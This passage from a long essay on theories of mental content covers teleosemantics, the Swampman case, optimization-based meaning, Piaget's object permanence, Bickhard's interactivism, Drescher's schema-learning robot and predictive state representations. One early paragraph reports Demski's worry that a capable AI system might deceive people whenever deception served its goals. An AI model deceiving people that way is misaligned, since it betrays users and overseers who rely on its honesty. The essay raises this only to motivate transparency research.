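The same can happen with two communities. In Britain, the first floor is the one above street level, while in the United States it is usually the one at street level. Suppose a British guest in an American hotel writes home, "My room is on the first floor." If the room is one flight up, the sentence is true by British usage and false by American usage. We can usually resolve this by asking who the guest was writing to. We shouldn't always choose the more powerful process, since botanists who call a cucumber a fruit aren't mistaken just because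 cooks outnumber them.

Choosing between optimization processes is harder when the symbol is a brain state. Natural selection and reward shaped the brain of Shea's lever-pressing rat in different directions, and we can't choose between them by asking whom the rat was addressing. Demski's account lets us describe what each process optimized a state to reflect, but it gives no rule for deciding which process determines whether the rat has made a mistake.

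Demski also discusses a worry from the book *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*. If rational agents choose everything they say for its consequences, they never choose it for its accuracy, and Demski's theory would then imply that their words mean nothing. He replies that accuracy can be a goal within a larger goal. Hikers who want to get home do better if they tell each other truthfully which paths are blocked, so they can aim at accuracy as a way of getting home. Demski sees a similar problem in AI, where a capable system might deceive people whenever deception served its goals. He suggests that research on AI transparency is partly about how to bring such systems into a community that can detect and discourage lies.

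### A man made by lightning

If a state gets its meaning from optimization, then an exact copy that no process had optimized might mean nothing. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes the best-known example, which Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a perfect physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices the difference.

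Davidson believed that Swampman had no thoughts and meant nothing by the sounds he made. He based this on Swampman's lack of a personal past, not on evolution. Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, Davidson wrote, because "it never cognized anything in the first place".

Many philosophers have the opposite intuition and use the example against teleosemantics. It is easy to accept that Swampman can't think about a particular person he has never met, like Davidson's mother. But Papineau grants that it seems odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in, since he will move towards the dry bank just as Davidson would. Swampman's heart raises the same question, because it pumps blood but has no selected function.

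### Swampman and the chemistry of water

Papineau's 2001 paper *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* compares teleosemantics with the claim that water is H₂O. We pick out water by its everyday role as the clear, tasteless liquid we drink, and chemists have discovered that H₂O fills that role in our world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined another substance, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same. You would drink XYZ if you were dying of thirst in an alien desert, but this doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O.

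The everyday role of beliefs is to respond to the world and combine with desires to guide what we do. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be the claim that states with a certain history of selection fill this role in the actual world. We can imagine a creature in which states without such a history fill it, just as we can imagine XYZ instead of H2O filling the role of water, but imagining these cases doesn't settle what fills either role in the actual world.

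Papineau had previously held that Swampman has no beliefs, whatever our intuitions. A student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, then asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious, but Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people eat cows and pigs, which are presumably conscious too. Killing Swamppeople seems wrong because they make plans and have relationships, and a creature with no representations could do neither.

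Papineau now thinks our moral concern depends on the everyday role and not on what fills it. Whether we should say that Swampman has "beliefs" depends on how we use the word. It might refer only to the kind of state that fills the role in our world, or to whatever fills the role in the imagined case. Papineau thinks teleosemantics is compatible with either use.

This reply works only because Swampman is imaginary. Papineau accepts that if there were plenty of real Swamppeople, teleosemantics would be false. In *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, Peters (2014) therefore tries to make the same objection using real organisms. A new trait that selection hasn't had time to favor is an obvious candidate. Suppose a mutation makes an animal's eyes sensitive to a new color, and on its first day the animal uses this sensitivity to find fruit. It seems to see the fruit, although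 no ancestor benefited from the sensitivity. A teleosemantic theorist could answer that the new state derives its function from older mechanisms for vision and learning, but would have to show this for each case.

The comparison with water has another weakness. As Papineau reports in his 2022 paper, Peter Schulte argues that a theory of what water is must explain how water behaves. Water covers 71% of the Earth, but that isn't its nature, because it doesn't explain why water flows or freezes, while being made of H₂O does. A history of selection seems unable to explain how a belief affects behavior now, because Swampman's states have the same effects without the history.

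Papineau answers that Schulte has too narrow a view of what can unite a natural kind. On Millikan's account, the members of a real kind resemble one another for a reason, so we can learn about some by studying others. Human hearts are alike because they descend from the same ancestral hearts, whereas Swampman's heart is like ours by luck. Some philosophers reply that psychologists could study Davidson and Swampman without knowing which was which, and would explain their memories and movements equally well. This makes it doubtful that history contributes to those explanations, even if it explains why they apply to so many creatures. Papineau allows that history may not add much to our understanding of how representation works today.

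### When Swampman starts to think

Another reply is that Swampman soon acquires a history. Shea would treat him like the machine that an earthquake assembles, whose behavior can count as success or failure soon after it first recharges. When Swampman climbs onto the dry bank and is more comfortable there, this feedback helps explain why he does it again. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, also allows Swampman's states to gain content, requiring only that something give them a function by explaining why the underlying structures persist.

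This reply is more believable for some thoughts than for others. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John imagine a swamp creature that complains about the smell of the swamp and asks for the nearest coffee shop. It has been smelling the swamp since it appeared, so its brain could begin adjusting its thoughts about the smell almost at once. But it has never come across coffee, so its brain might not be able to start adjusting its thoughts about coffee until it does.

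Even the thought about the smell would have no content when it first occurred, although an identical brain state an hour later would have some. People who find it obvious that Swampman can think are unlikely to accept that he has to wait at all. But because the delay is short, the theory is much less strange than one on which only evolution can provide content and Swampman could never think.

### Actual optimization and the appearance of it

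Demski at first said that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can predict them well by assuming they are optimized to match the world, just as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming she wants to win. James Diacoumis, a reader, objected that nothing had actually optimized Swampman's thoughts. Demski replied in 2025 by distinguishing historical optimization, which requires an actual optimizing process in a thing's past, from structural optimization, which requires only that we can predict the thing well by assuming there was one.

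Ramana and colleagues suggest making the structural idea more exact by comparing the lengths of different descriptions of a thing. If the shortest description has the form "the arrangement x that scores highest on this objective, subject to these constraints", and it is many bits shorter than any description that mentions no objective, we can model the thing as optimized for that objective.

Suppose a jigsaw puzzle has 20 square pieces, all in the right places. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to arrange the pieces, so if we already know their shapes, listing their positions takes log₂(20!), or about 61 bits. If the rule "choose the arrangement in which the most edges fit" takes 30 bits to write, it saves 31 bits. Each time someone swaps two pieces, we need another 7.6 bits to record which of the 190 possible pairs they swapped. After four swaps, the rule and the recorded swaps together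 save less than one bit, and after five they are longer than the list.

Now suppose you shook the pieces out of the box and they happened to land in the right places. The rule would still save 31 bits, because the calculation depends only on where the pieces are. The puzzle would be structurally optimized but not historically optimized, like Swampman.

Ramana and colleagues raise the difficulty that we can describe a rock briefly using the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed, but this doesn't give the rock a purpose. They answer that we should ask how much an objective shortens the description, given what else we know about the world. Observers who know different things may then disagree about what looks optimized. Some of the group welcome this, since there may also be no single answer to what a hammer is for when someone uses it as a doorstop.

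Demski's main example of a drawback of the structural view is a cloud of gas. Atoms of gas pass through so many arrangements, in so many parts of the universe, that somewhere a patch of them will briefly spell "1+1=2". If structural optimization is enough for meaning, this accidental pattern means that one plus one is two, whereas on the historical view it means nothing.

We might object that the gas doesn't look optimized, because assuming random motion predicts gas in general much better. Demski answers that we need to be able to consider things individually, and that assuming a purpose predicts this patch very well at this moment. He admits in a footnote that he isn't sure about this.

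We could take the context into account by counting the bits needed to specify the patch. If one patch in a trillion spells something, specifying it takes about 40 bits, which could cancel whatever we save by treating it as a message. But if the universe is so large that we would expect a Swampman to form somewhere by chance, specifying his location would take far more bits, so this method could also rule out his thoughts. I don't see an easy way to keep Swampman and exclude the gas by looking only at how improbable each is.

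Demski sees a reasonable case for either view. If he chose the historical view, he would mostly be content to deny that Swampman's first thoughts refer to anything, because the scenario depends on a miracle and doesn't seem important for AI safety. He also suggests, less seriously, that the philosopher who invented Swampman did the optimizing, because most speaking humans that could form by chance would talk nonsense and philosophers deliberately pick one who doesn't.

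### Where purposes begin

A shopping list is about groceries because the person who wrote it was thinking about groceries. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means aboutness. A thought has original intentionality if it doesn't get its aboutness from someone else's thoughts. People make a similar distinction about purposes. A hammer has a derived purpose because someone made it to drive nails.

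The historical view seems to make every purpose derived. Demski traces a language model's purposes to its training algorithm, the algorithm's purposes to the people who wrote it, and those people's purposes to evolution. If every purpose has to come from an earlier one, there can be no first purpose.

The natural answer is to stop at natural selection. But Demski was baffled to find that Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental*, which also derives our purposes from natural selection, says that humans have original intentionality. A comment on his post helps explain this by separating two ideas that philosophers often confuse. Intentionality is original if no other intentionality brought it about, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Natural selection has no thoughts, so human thoughts can be its products and still be original. This fits with the Stanford Encyclopedia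 of Philosophy's account of teleological theories, most of which try to derive intentionality from natural things that aren't mental.

The same distinction applies to language models. Their developers had thoughts about what they were making, so any intentionality the models have is presumably not original. But it could still be intrinsic, if training gave their inner states content that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them.

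The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoids the regress by denying that anything has an original purpose. Ramana and colleagues illustrate his view with the first wings, which may have helped animals keep their balance before they helped them glide. At some point it became more useful to describe them as wings for gliding, but there was no exact moment when they became so. Demski is also inclined to think it is a mistake to search for original purposes. On the structural view, simple optimizing processes can arise by chance and select for better ones, so purposes can appear gradually.

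### Doing without history

Diacoumis proposes a way to count Swampman's thoughts as meaningful without also counting the gas that spells "1+1=2". In his comments on *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he argues that content depends on the roles of producer and consumer, and that a system can have these roles without any history of optimization. Swampman has eyes and a brain that produce states, and muscles that respond to them, all connected as ours are. The gas has no such producer. If someone reads it, the content is in the reader's mind, and the gas itself has none. The table compares his proposal with the others.

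| | Swampman's first thought | Swampman's thoughts after some learning | "1+1=2" in gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of evolution only | No content | No content | No content |
| History of evolution or learning | No content | Content | No content |
| Structural optimization | Content | Content | Content |
| Producer and consumer roles | Content | Content | No content |

Diacoumis's proposal agrees best with most people's intuitions, but he admits that without a history of selection, it is hard to say which consumer fixes a state's content when several use it. It is also hard to say when something has gone wrong. Imagine a Swampman who has always reached slightly to the left of what he sees. If you did this, we could say that your vision or your arm was failing to do what evolution and practice had shaped it to do. Swampman has no such history, so we may not be able to tell from his present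 structure alone whether his vision is wrong, his arm is wrong, or he is a creature that reaches to the left of things.

In an online discussion of misrepresentation, another reader suggested doing without purposes and treating error as bad prediction. If you mistake a cow for a horse at night, you expect to see a horse when you shine a flashlight on it, and you are wrong because that expectation fails. If you had expected a horse's coat or a cow's with equal probability, your brain state might mean *horse or cow*, and you would have made no mistake. This account applies to Swampman from his first moment. It also applies to a stargazer who mistakes a comet for a star, though that mistake probably never affected anyone's survival.

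But a false belief can also lead to good predictions. A child who believes in Santa Claus expects to find presents on Christmas morning and an empty glass where the milk was, and is right every year. We could say that the child would make a bad prediction about what a hidden camera would record, but then the content of the belief depends on predictions the child may never have made. Predictions also have content. If you expect a horse, something must make your expectation about horses, and we can't explain that by another prediction without starting a new regress. The proposal would avoid the regress if the simplest expectations were about what the agent will sense when it acts, and if the agent could check them without already representing anything else.

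## Representations built through action

A baby who closes her hand on a rattle feels it press against her palm. If she expected that feeling, she can check whether she was right without first representing the rattle, because she only needs to compare the feeling she expected with the one she gets. Constructive theorists try to show how simple expectations like this one could develop into richer thoughts, such as the thought that the rattle is still there when nobody is holding it.

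### How an infant builds a lasting object

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) thought that infants have to work out for themselves that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them. In *Summary of Presentation by Prof. Murray on Piaget and Cognitive Development*, Armengol and Jakhelln describe his position as constructivism, the view that children construct the basic categories of thought as they develop instead of being born with them.

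The building blocks are schemes, repeatable patterns of action such as grasping and sucking. When a baby meets something new, she first treats it as something one of her schemes already fits, so she grasps a new rattle as she would a finger. Piaget called this assimilation. If the scheme doesn't work, she may change it, which he called accommodation. A beach ball is too wide for one hand, so she learns to hold it between two and expects to use both hands the next time she sees something that big.

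Piaget studied the idea of a lasting object by playing hiding games with his own children. At about six months, a baby who watches you cover a toy with a cloth usually stops reaching for it. From about eight months she will uncover the toy, but she makes a mistake known as the A-not-B error. After finding a toy hidden at place A at least three times in a row, she watches an experimenter hide it at place B, and a few seconds later she searches at A. Babies usually stop making this error at around twelve months.

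Piaget's explanation was that the baby doesn't yet separate the toy from the action that brings it back. She has learned that reaching to A produces the toy, and for her the toy is still partly what she gets by reaching there.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama review later experiments that make this explanation less convincing. Babies make the error more often the more times the experimenter has hidden the toy at A, and only after a delay of about three seconds at eight months and five seconds at ten months. They do much better if they stand during the B trials instead of sitting. They also don't reliably make the error when researchers measure where they look instead of where they reach. In one experiment, researchers moved babies to the other side of the table, so that B was on the side of the baby's body where A had been. The babies reached to the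 same side of their body as before and found the toy.

Standing up helps babies avoid the A-not-B error, which it shouldn't do if they simply lacked the idea of a lasting object. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith explain the error by a conflict between the habit of reaching to A and a short-term memory of seeing the toy at B. Their explanation fits the experiments better than Piaget's, but it is compatible with his broader claim that our knowledge of objects grows out of action. A baby who looks at B while reaching to A has not yet connected what guides her eyes with what guides her hand.

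Other evidence suggests that infants have less to construct than Piaget thought. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon and colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back towards a hidden box. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when the box stopped it, as if they expected the box to still be there.

### Knowledge that fits without matching

Ernst von Glasersfeld (1917–2010), a philosopher and psychologist, turned Piaget's account into a general view of knowledge called radical constructivism. He argued that nobody can check whether knowledge matches the world, as we usually think it does. We would have to compare our ideas with the world as it is apart from our experience, and looking at the world only gives us more experience. But we can find out whether an idea works. He called an idea viable if we can act on it and reach our goal without running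 into obstacles.

He compared viable ideas to keys. A burglar's key may be shaped very differently from the owner's and still open the door. The burglar then knows that the key fits, but not what the inside of the lock looks like. Similarly, reaching to A is a viable way of getting the toy until someone hides it at B. The baby's failure then shows that her expectation was wrong, but not what she should expect instead.

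This explains how an agent can improve its ideas, but a theory of representation also has to specify what a particular state is about and what would make it false.

### States that indicate possible interactions

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard tries to supply both in a theory he calls interactivism. On this theory, a state represents by indicating which interactions are now possible. We can apply it to the frog in four steps:

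1. Light from the pond affects the frog's visual system, which ends up in one state in some surroundings and in another state in others.
2. In the first state, the frog is ready to flick its tongue and then swallow. The state therefore indicates that flicking will be followed by something to swallow.
3. Some surroundings would support this interaction and others wouldn't, so the indication is true or false of the frog's present surroundings.
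4. If the frog flicks its tongue and catches nothing, it ends up in a different state from the one indicated. This difference can affect what it does next.

The frog's state has a truth condition because the interaction presupposes something about the surroundings. The frog doesn't need to know what a fly is, and nothing in it describes what the interaction presupposes. It can also detect a failure without a second representation of the pond, because a failure leaves it in a state other than the indicated one. Bickhard thus avoids the regress in which one prediction gets its content from another.

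On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a speck is wrong whether or not anything in the frog registers the error. Bickhard thinks a theory of representation must explain how organisms detect their own errors, because they can't learn from errors they don't detect. But a failed interaction shows only that something the frog presupposed was false. It doesn't show, for example, whether the fly moved or was never there.

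Some errors also escape detection. Certain bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of sugar, and they will do the same with saccharin, which doesn't feed them. The swimming goes just as it would with sugar, so the bacterium can't detect the error. Bickhard still counts it as an error, because swimming helps to keep the bacterium alive only if it leads to food. He therefore relies on function, as teleosemantic theorists do, but defines it by what keeps the organism alive now instead of by its ancestors' success.

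A single indication falls far short of representing an object, so Bickhard explains the representation of objects through webs of indications. A child can turn a toy block over, drop it, chew it or put it in a box. After most of these actions, she can still get back to the others. If she puts the block in the box, she can take it out and chew it. The whole web stays available through many changes to the block, but not if the block is burned. On this view, the child represents the block by having a web of indications that stays available in this way. This is Bickhard's version of Piaget's permanent object.

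### The argument against codes

Bickhard, in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, contrasts his theory with what he calls encodingism, which treats representations as basically codes for things in the world. He argues that encodingism is incoherent. Morse code shows why:

1. Three dots stand for the letter S. This is useful because dots can travel down a telegraph wire and letters can't.
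2. Someone who sets up or uses the code must already know about the letter S, and the dots get their content from it.
3. A code can therefore pass on content that already exists, but it can't create any.
4. If every mental representation were a code, the most basic ones would have no existing content to pass on.

Suppose X is one of these basic symbols. If we say X stands for whatever X stands for, we haven't given it any content. If we say X stands for horses, someone has to know about horses to connect the two, and X was supposed to explain how anyone could know about horses. Bickhard calls this the empty symbol problem. He accepts that people and other organisms use codes, but thinks codes can arise only after interactions have provided some content for them to carry. In *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, Mirski and Bickhard (2019) apply the criticism to every model of cognition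 that relies on codes in this way, not just those in neuroscience.

Teleosemantic theorists can reject the fourth step. People who design a telegraph code have to know about letters, but natural selection can connect a frog's state with food without anyone knowing about either. Bickhard could reply that this connection means nothing to the frog, but on Millikan's theory the state has a consumer, the mechanism that controls the frog's tongue. The argument is therefore strong against the view that correlation is enough for content, and weaker against theories that already require a consumer. Bickhard and Millikan still disagree about whether content depends on what the consumer is ready to do now or on what made it successful in the past.

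Bickhard also thinks that interactivism makes some form of constructivism unavoidable. In reasoning quoted in *Naming Does Not Necessitate Existence* (Downes, 2007), he argues that the world can't press a skill into a passive mind the way a seal presses its shape into wax, so organisms have to construct their own ways of interacting. They don't know in advance which of these will work, so they have to try them out.

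### A program that discovers hidden conditions

Gary Drescher turned this kind of trial and error into an algorithm. He proposed it as a model of Piaget's theory in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I* (1980) and developed it in his MIT thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), which he published as a book in 1991. Ramstad's *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993) describes how the program works and reports his own attempt to rebuild it.

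The program controls a simulated robot in a world of 49 squares. The robot can move its hand or its gaze one step in any of four directions, and it can close or open its hand, which makes ten actions in all. It has about 140 sensor items, each either on or off. One, for example, is on when something is touching the left side of the hand. The program starts with no information about how the items and actions are related.

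Everything it learns takes the form of schemas, each with a context, an action and a result. One schema might have the context "an object is in view at P", the action "move the hand to P" and the result "touch". This doesn't tell the robot to move its hand. It predicts what will happen if the robot does so in that context. Holmes and Isbell, in *Schema Learning*, define a schema's reliability as

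Rel = P(result at time t + 1 | context and action at time t)

or in other words, how often the result follows when the robot takes the action in the right context.

Suppose the program has these records, with invented figures:

| What the robot does | Chance that a touch follows |
|---|---|
| Anything except moving its hand to P | 2% |
| Moves its hand to P | 25% |
| Moves its hand to P with an object in view there | 95% |

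The program starts with a blank schema for each action and looks for results. Moving the hand to P makes a touch 12.5 times as likely, so it creates a schema in which that action leads to a touch in any context. (Getting to P may take several steps, which Drescher's program can learn to combine into one action.)

The new schema is only 25% reliable, so the program searches for items that affect the schema's success. An object in view at P makes success 3.8 times as likely, so the program keeps the first schema and creates a second with this item in its context.

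But if the robot is looking elsewhere, its sensors may not show whether there is an object at P. The only evidence is then that successes tend to occur close together in time. Suppose the object has a 1 in 200 chance of moving at each time step. If the robot has just touched it at P, the chance that it has not moved ten steps later is (199/200)¹⁰, or about 95%, although only 25% of all attempts result in a touch. Drescher calls such a schema locally consistent. When a schema is unreliable but locally consistent, the program creates a synthetic item, which stands for whatever condition makes the schema succeed.

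No sensor detects this condition directly, so the program infers the synthetic item's state from other evidence. It turns the item on if moving the hand to P has just produced a touch, and off if the movement produced no touch. It also turns the item on when a more reliable schema predicts a touch, as when there is an object in view at P. Without new evidence, the item stays on or off for as long as it usually does, and then its state becomes unknown.

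Suppose the robot touches the object at P, takes its hand away and looks elsewhere. Every sensor item that responded to the object is now off, but the synthetic item is still on. The program can use the synthetic item in the context or result of other schemas, just as it uses sensor items, so it has added something to its vocabulary that its sensors couldn't express.

The item's content is still open to question. Suppose the touch sensor breaks while the object is at P. The robot moves its hand there and feels nothing, so the program turns the item off. This is correct if the item means that moving the hand to P would produce a touch, but wrong if it means that there is an object at P. At first, nothing in the program supports the second interpretation. It becomes more plausible once the program also uses the item to predict what the robot will see, because the robot can then see the object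 at P that it failed to feel.

### What the program learned

The first schema Drescher's program built predicted that closing the hand results in a closed hand. The program later learned that the robot can grasp an object at the left side of its hand. It also built 55 of the 80 possible schemas that predict how something in view shifts from one position to the next when the gaze moves.

According to Ramstad, the program then created synthetic items for many positions, which together worked as a map of where the robot could touch things. Other synthetic items formed a map of where it could see things. The program also learned to connect the two maps, so that if there was something to touch at a position, it predicted that turning the gaze there would bring an object into view.

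Ramstad ran his version twenty times with different random actions. It built most of the kinds of simple schema that Drescher had reported, including a median of 42 of the 80 schemas for shifts in view. It never built the schemas predicting that moving the gaze or hand away from a position turns off the item for that position. It also couldn't carry out combined actions like moving the hand to P from anywhere, so Ramstad couldn't test Drescher's most interesting results, which are about objects that the robot can touch or see. The evidence for those results comes from single runs of Drescher's program.

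Those runs ended when the computer ran out of memory, although it had over four thousand processors. The version in Drescher's book had room for about 7,400 schemas, and the program never deleted one. The robot's world contained only two objects besides its own body and hand.

The program might also make something like the A-not-B error. Its synthetic items for touch are about positions, so repeatedly finding the toy at A could turn on the item for A. Seeing someone move the toy to B would turn that item off only if the program had already learned how what it sees is connected to the item.

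Holmes and Isbell found a more general weakness when they tested Drescher's method in small artificial worlds whose sensors don't fully reveal the world's state. In one of these, its predictions were wrong 42.6% of the time with synthetic items and 39.9% of the time without them. The method keeps an item on for its usual duration, which is reasonable for objects that stay put but not for conditions that change quickly. Holmes and Isbell instead used other schemas to predict when an item would change, and created items even for schemas that were not locally consistent. These and other changes reduced the error to 2%. On four test problems, their method came within two percentage points of predictive state representations, which describe a situation by the probabilities of future observations.

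Researchers are still working on how to learn the effects of actions when some relevant conditions are hidden. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) presents a method for recovering a complete model of these effects from records that omit some of the conditions and some of the objects the actions involve.

### Norms that come from habits

When a prediction fails, Drescher's program revises its schemas and synthetic items, but it doesn't need successful predictions to keep itself running. Barandiaran and Rama argue that behavior has a purpose of its own only if failure matters to the agent. Like Bickhard, they start from organisms that must keep themselves going. On their account, the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body now relies on it to do so, regardless of the history of earlier hearts.

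They extend this idea to habits. Each time you repeat a habit, you strengthen the connections and muscles behind it, much as a river deepens its own bed. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, they say, but most habits rely on one another. When you reach into the fridge, your leg has to hold your weight as you lean forward, and opening your hand is useful only if your arm has brought it to the right place. An action can therefore fail to do what your other actions rely on it to do, and on a larger scale it can disrupt the whole network of habits that makes up your way of life.

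Goals depend on one another in a similar way. Barandiaran and Rama imagine a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favorite glass. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, and the nearby shop has run out of the right brand, so the guest tries a café. If the café had none either, the guest might settle for another drink. This behavior is purposeful because the goal starts it, keeps it on course despite obstacles, and affects what the guest does after succeeding or failing. A faulty washing machine that endlessly repeats its cycle doesn't meet these conditions.

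Barandiaran and Rama can distinguish an agent's goal from what actually happens by looking at what the agent does when it fails to get what it was after. If a goal were defined as whatever state a system tends to end up in, every animal would have death as its main goal. A system could also never miss its goal, because wherever it ended up would be the goal.

They treat the A-not-B error as a failure of coordination. The baby needs her eyes and hands to work together to get the toy she wants, but her memory of the toy draws her towards B while her habit of reaching draws her towards A. Some evidence suggests that she does have the goal of getting the toy. Babies change direction if someone moves the box they are heading for, and they look at the adults more right after searching in the wrong place, as though they had expected to find the toy.

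This account also applies to the Swampman who always reaches to the left of what he sees. His eyes and arm don't work together, so something is wrong even though he has no history. But the lack of coordination doesn't show whether the error is in his eyes or his arm.

Harmful habits are harder for the theory to explain. Suppose someone's friendships and daily routine revolve around drinking. Drinking helps maintain this web of habits, so giving it up might count as the failure. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that drinking damages the body, but they don't explain how the body's norms apply to habits. They also say their paper is about purpose and leaves the theory of meaning open. To say that the baby represents the toy as at A, and not just that she reached to the wrong place, we would need to add something like Bickhard's indications.

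### Does anything that works count as true?

Critics of von Glasersfeld worry that he has replaced truth with usefulness. A sailor who believes that the stars are fixed to a sphere turning around the Earth can navigate by them and reach port, and so can a sailor who believes that the Earth turns. If knowledge only has to be viable, both seem to know how the heavens work, although their beliefs contradict each other. This view could easily lead to the claim that any belief is true for a person who can manage with it.

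Von Glasersfeld answers that different keys may open a lock, but most won't. A sailor who believes rocks are soft will soon be in trouble. We can also prefer one viable idea to another because it works in more situations. For example, the idea that the Earth turns helps us launch satellites as well as navigate. But he wouldn't conclude that this idea is closer to how the world really is.

This reply excludes the most extreme relativism, but it leaves unclear what it means for an idea to work. The sailor's belief has worked only if she has actually reached port, not if she just thinks she has. If "she reached port" is also only a viable idea, we have to ask what makes that idea work, and the same question comes up again.

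Bickhard's theory gives a better answer, because there is a fact about whether moving your hand to a certain place would produce a touch. You can be wrong about it even if you are happy with your belief and never test it. We can extend this to the sailor by including interactions she will never attempt. If there were a solid sphere of stars, as she believes, a spacecraft that traveled far enough would hit it. No spacecraft would, so her belief is false, however well she navigates.

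The drawback is that the content of a belief depends on a huge number of interactions, most of which nobody will ever carry out. And if two theories agreed about every possible interaction, Bickhard would seemingly have to say they had the same content. Someone who thinks theories can differ in their claims about things we could never detect will reject this.

### Thoughts about Caesar

A natural objection is that indications of possible interactions could never add up to thoughts about distant or past things. The frog's state is about what the frog can catch now, and the robot's synthetic item is about something within reach. But you can believe that Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, even though you can't do anything to Caesar or find out what would happen if you did.

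Distance is the easier problem, because one interaction can make another possible. Walking to the kitchen lets you open the fridge, and taking a train to a town you have never visited lets you look around it. A web of such indications can extend far beyond your immediate reach.

Representations of the past are harder for a constructive theory to explain. Suppose a bird buries worms and nuts, and the worms rot after a few days. The bird does best if it digs up worms it buried recently and otherwise looks for nuts. To do this, it needs a state that depends on how long ago it buried the worms. A constructive theorist could say that when the bird goes back for its worms, it presupposes that it buried them recently, so its state is partly about the past.

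But the bird only needs the worms to be fresh now. If someone had secretly replaced a rotten worm with a fresh one, the bird would still get a good meal, so its state may just mean that there is a fresh worm here. Your belief about Caesar raises the same difficulty. It leads you to expect certain sentences in history books. If ancient writers had invented the crossing, you would still find those sentences, but your belief would be false.

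A more promising reply is that we build such thoughts from parts. A child can learn what crossing is by wading through streams, what a person is by dealing with people, and what "before" means by doing one thing and then another. Bickhard also argues that we can reflect on our own interactions and represent features of them, such as their order or number. The child could then think of a person who crossed a river before anyone now alive was born, even though the child cannot interact with that person. Papineau can make a similar reply about the desire to bury a phone under a magnolia tree.

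This would explain how you can think about a river crossing in the distant past, but not what makes your belief about Caesar rather than someone else who crossed a river. Perhaps "Caesar" refers to him because the name reached you through a chain of people going back to those who knew him. But then part of your belief's content comes from a link to Caesar that you didn't build through your own actions and predictions.

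## States constructed from predictions and choices

When Drescher's program finds that reaching to a place only sometimes produces a touch, it adds an item that stands for the hidden condition that the touch depends on. It could instead ignore the condition and track how likely a touch is. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) develops a mathematical theory of this kind, in which an agent's state is a list of predictions about what it would observe if it took certain actions. Constructive decision theory, which comes from economics and computer science, builds states from an agent's choices. Both theories construct the states that most formal models of agents take as given.

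### A table of histories and tests

Suppose a robot can either reach to a spot P or wait. A toy starts at P. Each time the robot waits, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the toy moves from P to a shelf out of reach, or back to P if it was on the shelf. Reaching doesn't move the toy. The robot feels a touch if it reaches while the toy is at P, and otherwise it feels nothing.

A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A test is a sequence of actions and observations that could come next, such as "wait and feel nothing, then reach and feel a touch". The prediction for a test t after a history h, written p(t|h), is the probability of getting the test's observations if the robot takes its actions. We can arrange these predictions in a table with a row for each history and a column for each test. The full table is infinite, but a small part of it looks like this:

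| History | Reach, touch | Reach, no touch | Wait, reach, touch | Wait twice, reach, touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Waited once | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Waited twice | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.53125 |
| Waited, then reached and felt nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns from which we can calculate all the others by multiplying each column by a fixed weight and adding the results. One column isn't enough here. No multiple of the first column gives the third, for example, because the last row has 0 in the first and 0.25 in the third. But the first and third columns together give the other two:

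(reach, no touch) = 4 × (wait, reach, touch) − 3 × (reach, touch)

(wait twice, reach, touch) = 1.5 × (wait, reach, touch) − 0.5 × (reach, touch)

In the second row, for example, 4 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.75 = 0.25. The same weights work in every row, and any other test, however long, has weights like these. The rank is therefore two. "Reach, touch" and "wait, reach, touch" are core tests, and the robot's state is its list of predictions for them. The state is (1, 0.75) at the start and (0.75, 0.625) after the robot waits once.

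If Q is the set of core tests, the general rule is

p(t|h) = p(Q|h) · m_t

where p(Q|h) is the list of predictions for the core tests and m_t is the list of weights for the test t. The dot means that we multiply each prediction by its weight and add the results.

When the robot takes an action a and observes o, it needs a new prediction for each core test q:

p(q|hao) = p(aoq|h) / p(ao|h) = (p(Q|h) · m_aoq) / (p(Q|h) · m_ao)

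Here hao is the old history followed by a and o. Suppose the robot has waited once, and now it reaches and feels nothing. The chance of this was 0.25. The chance of feeling nothing and then a touch on an immediate second reach was zero, because reaching doesn't move the toy. If the robot waited between the two reaches, the chance of feeling nothing and then a touch was 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Dividing these last two chances by 0.25 gives the new state (0, 0.25), as in the last row of the table. The robot can do this calculation using only its old state and the weights, so it doesn't need to remember its history or represent the toy.

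### Core tests and hidden states

The usual model of this robot's situation has two hidden states, one with the toy at P and one with the toy on the shelf, and a probability for each. Littman and colleagues prove that a predictive model never needs more core tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. Each hidden state fixes the probability of every test, and we can write these probabilities as a row. With k hidden states there are k of these rows, and each row of the table is a weighted average of them, so the table's rank is at most k.

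The number of core tests can be less than k, the number of hidden states. Suppose the toy is either red or blue, and its color doesn't affect anything the robot feels. A model that includes color has four hidden states, but the robot still needs only two core tests.

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, show that predictive models can describe some systems that no model with a finite number of hidden states can. Herbert Jaeger constructed one such system, which needs only three core tests. Predictive models can do this because their weights can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a hidden-state model.

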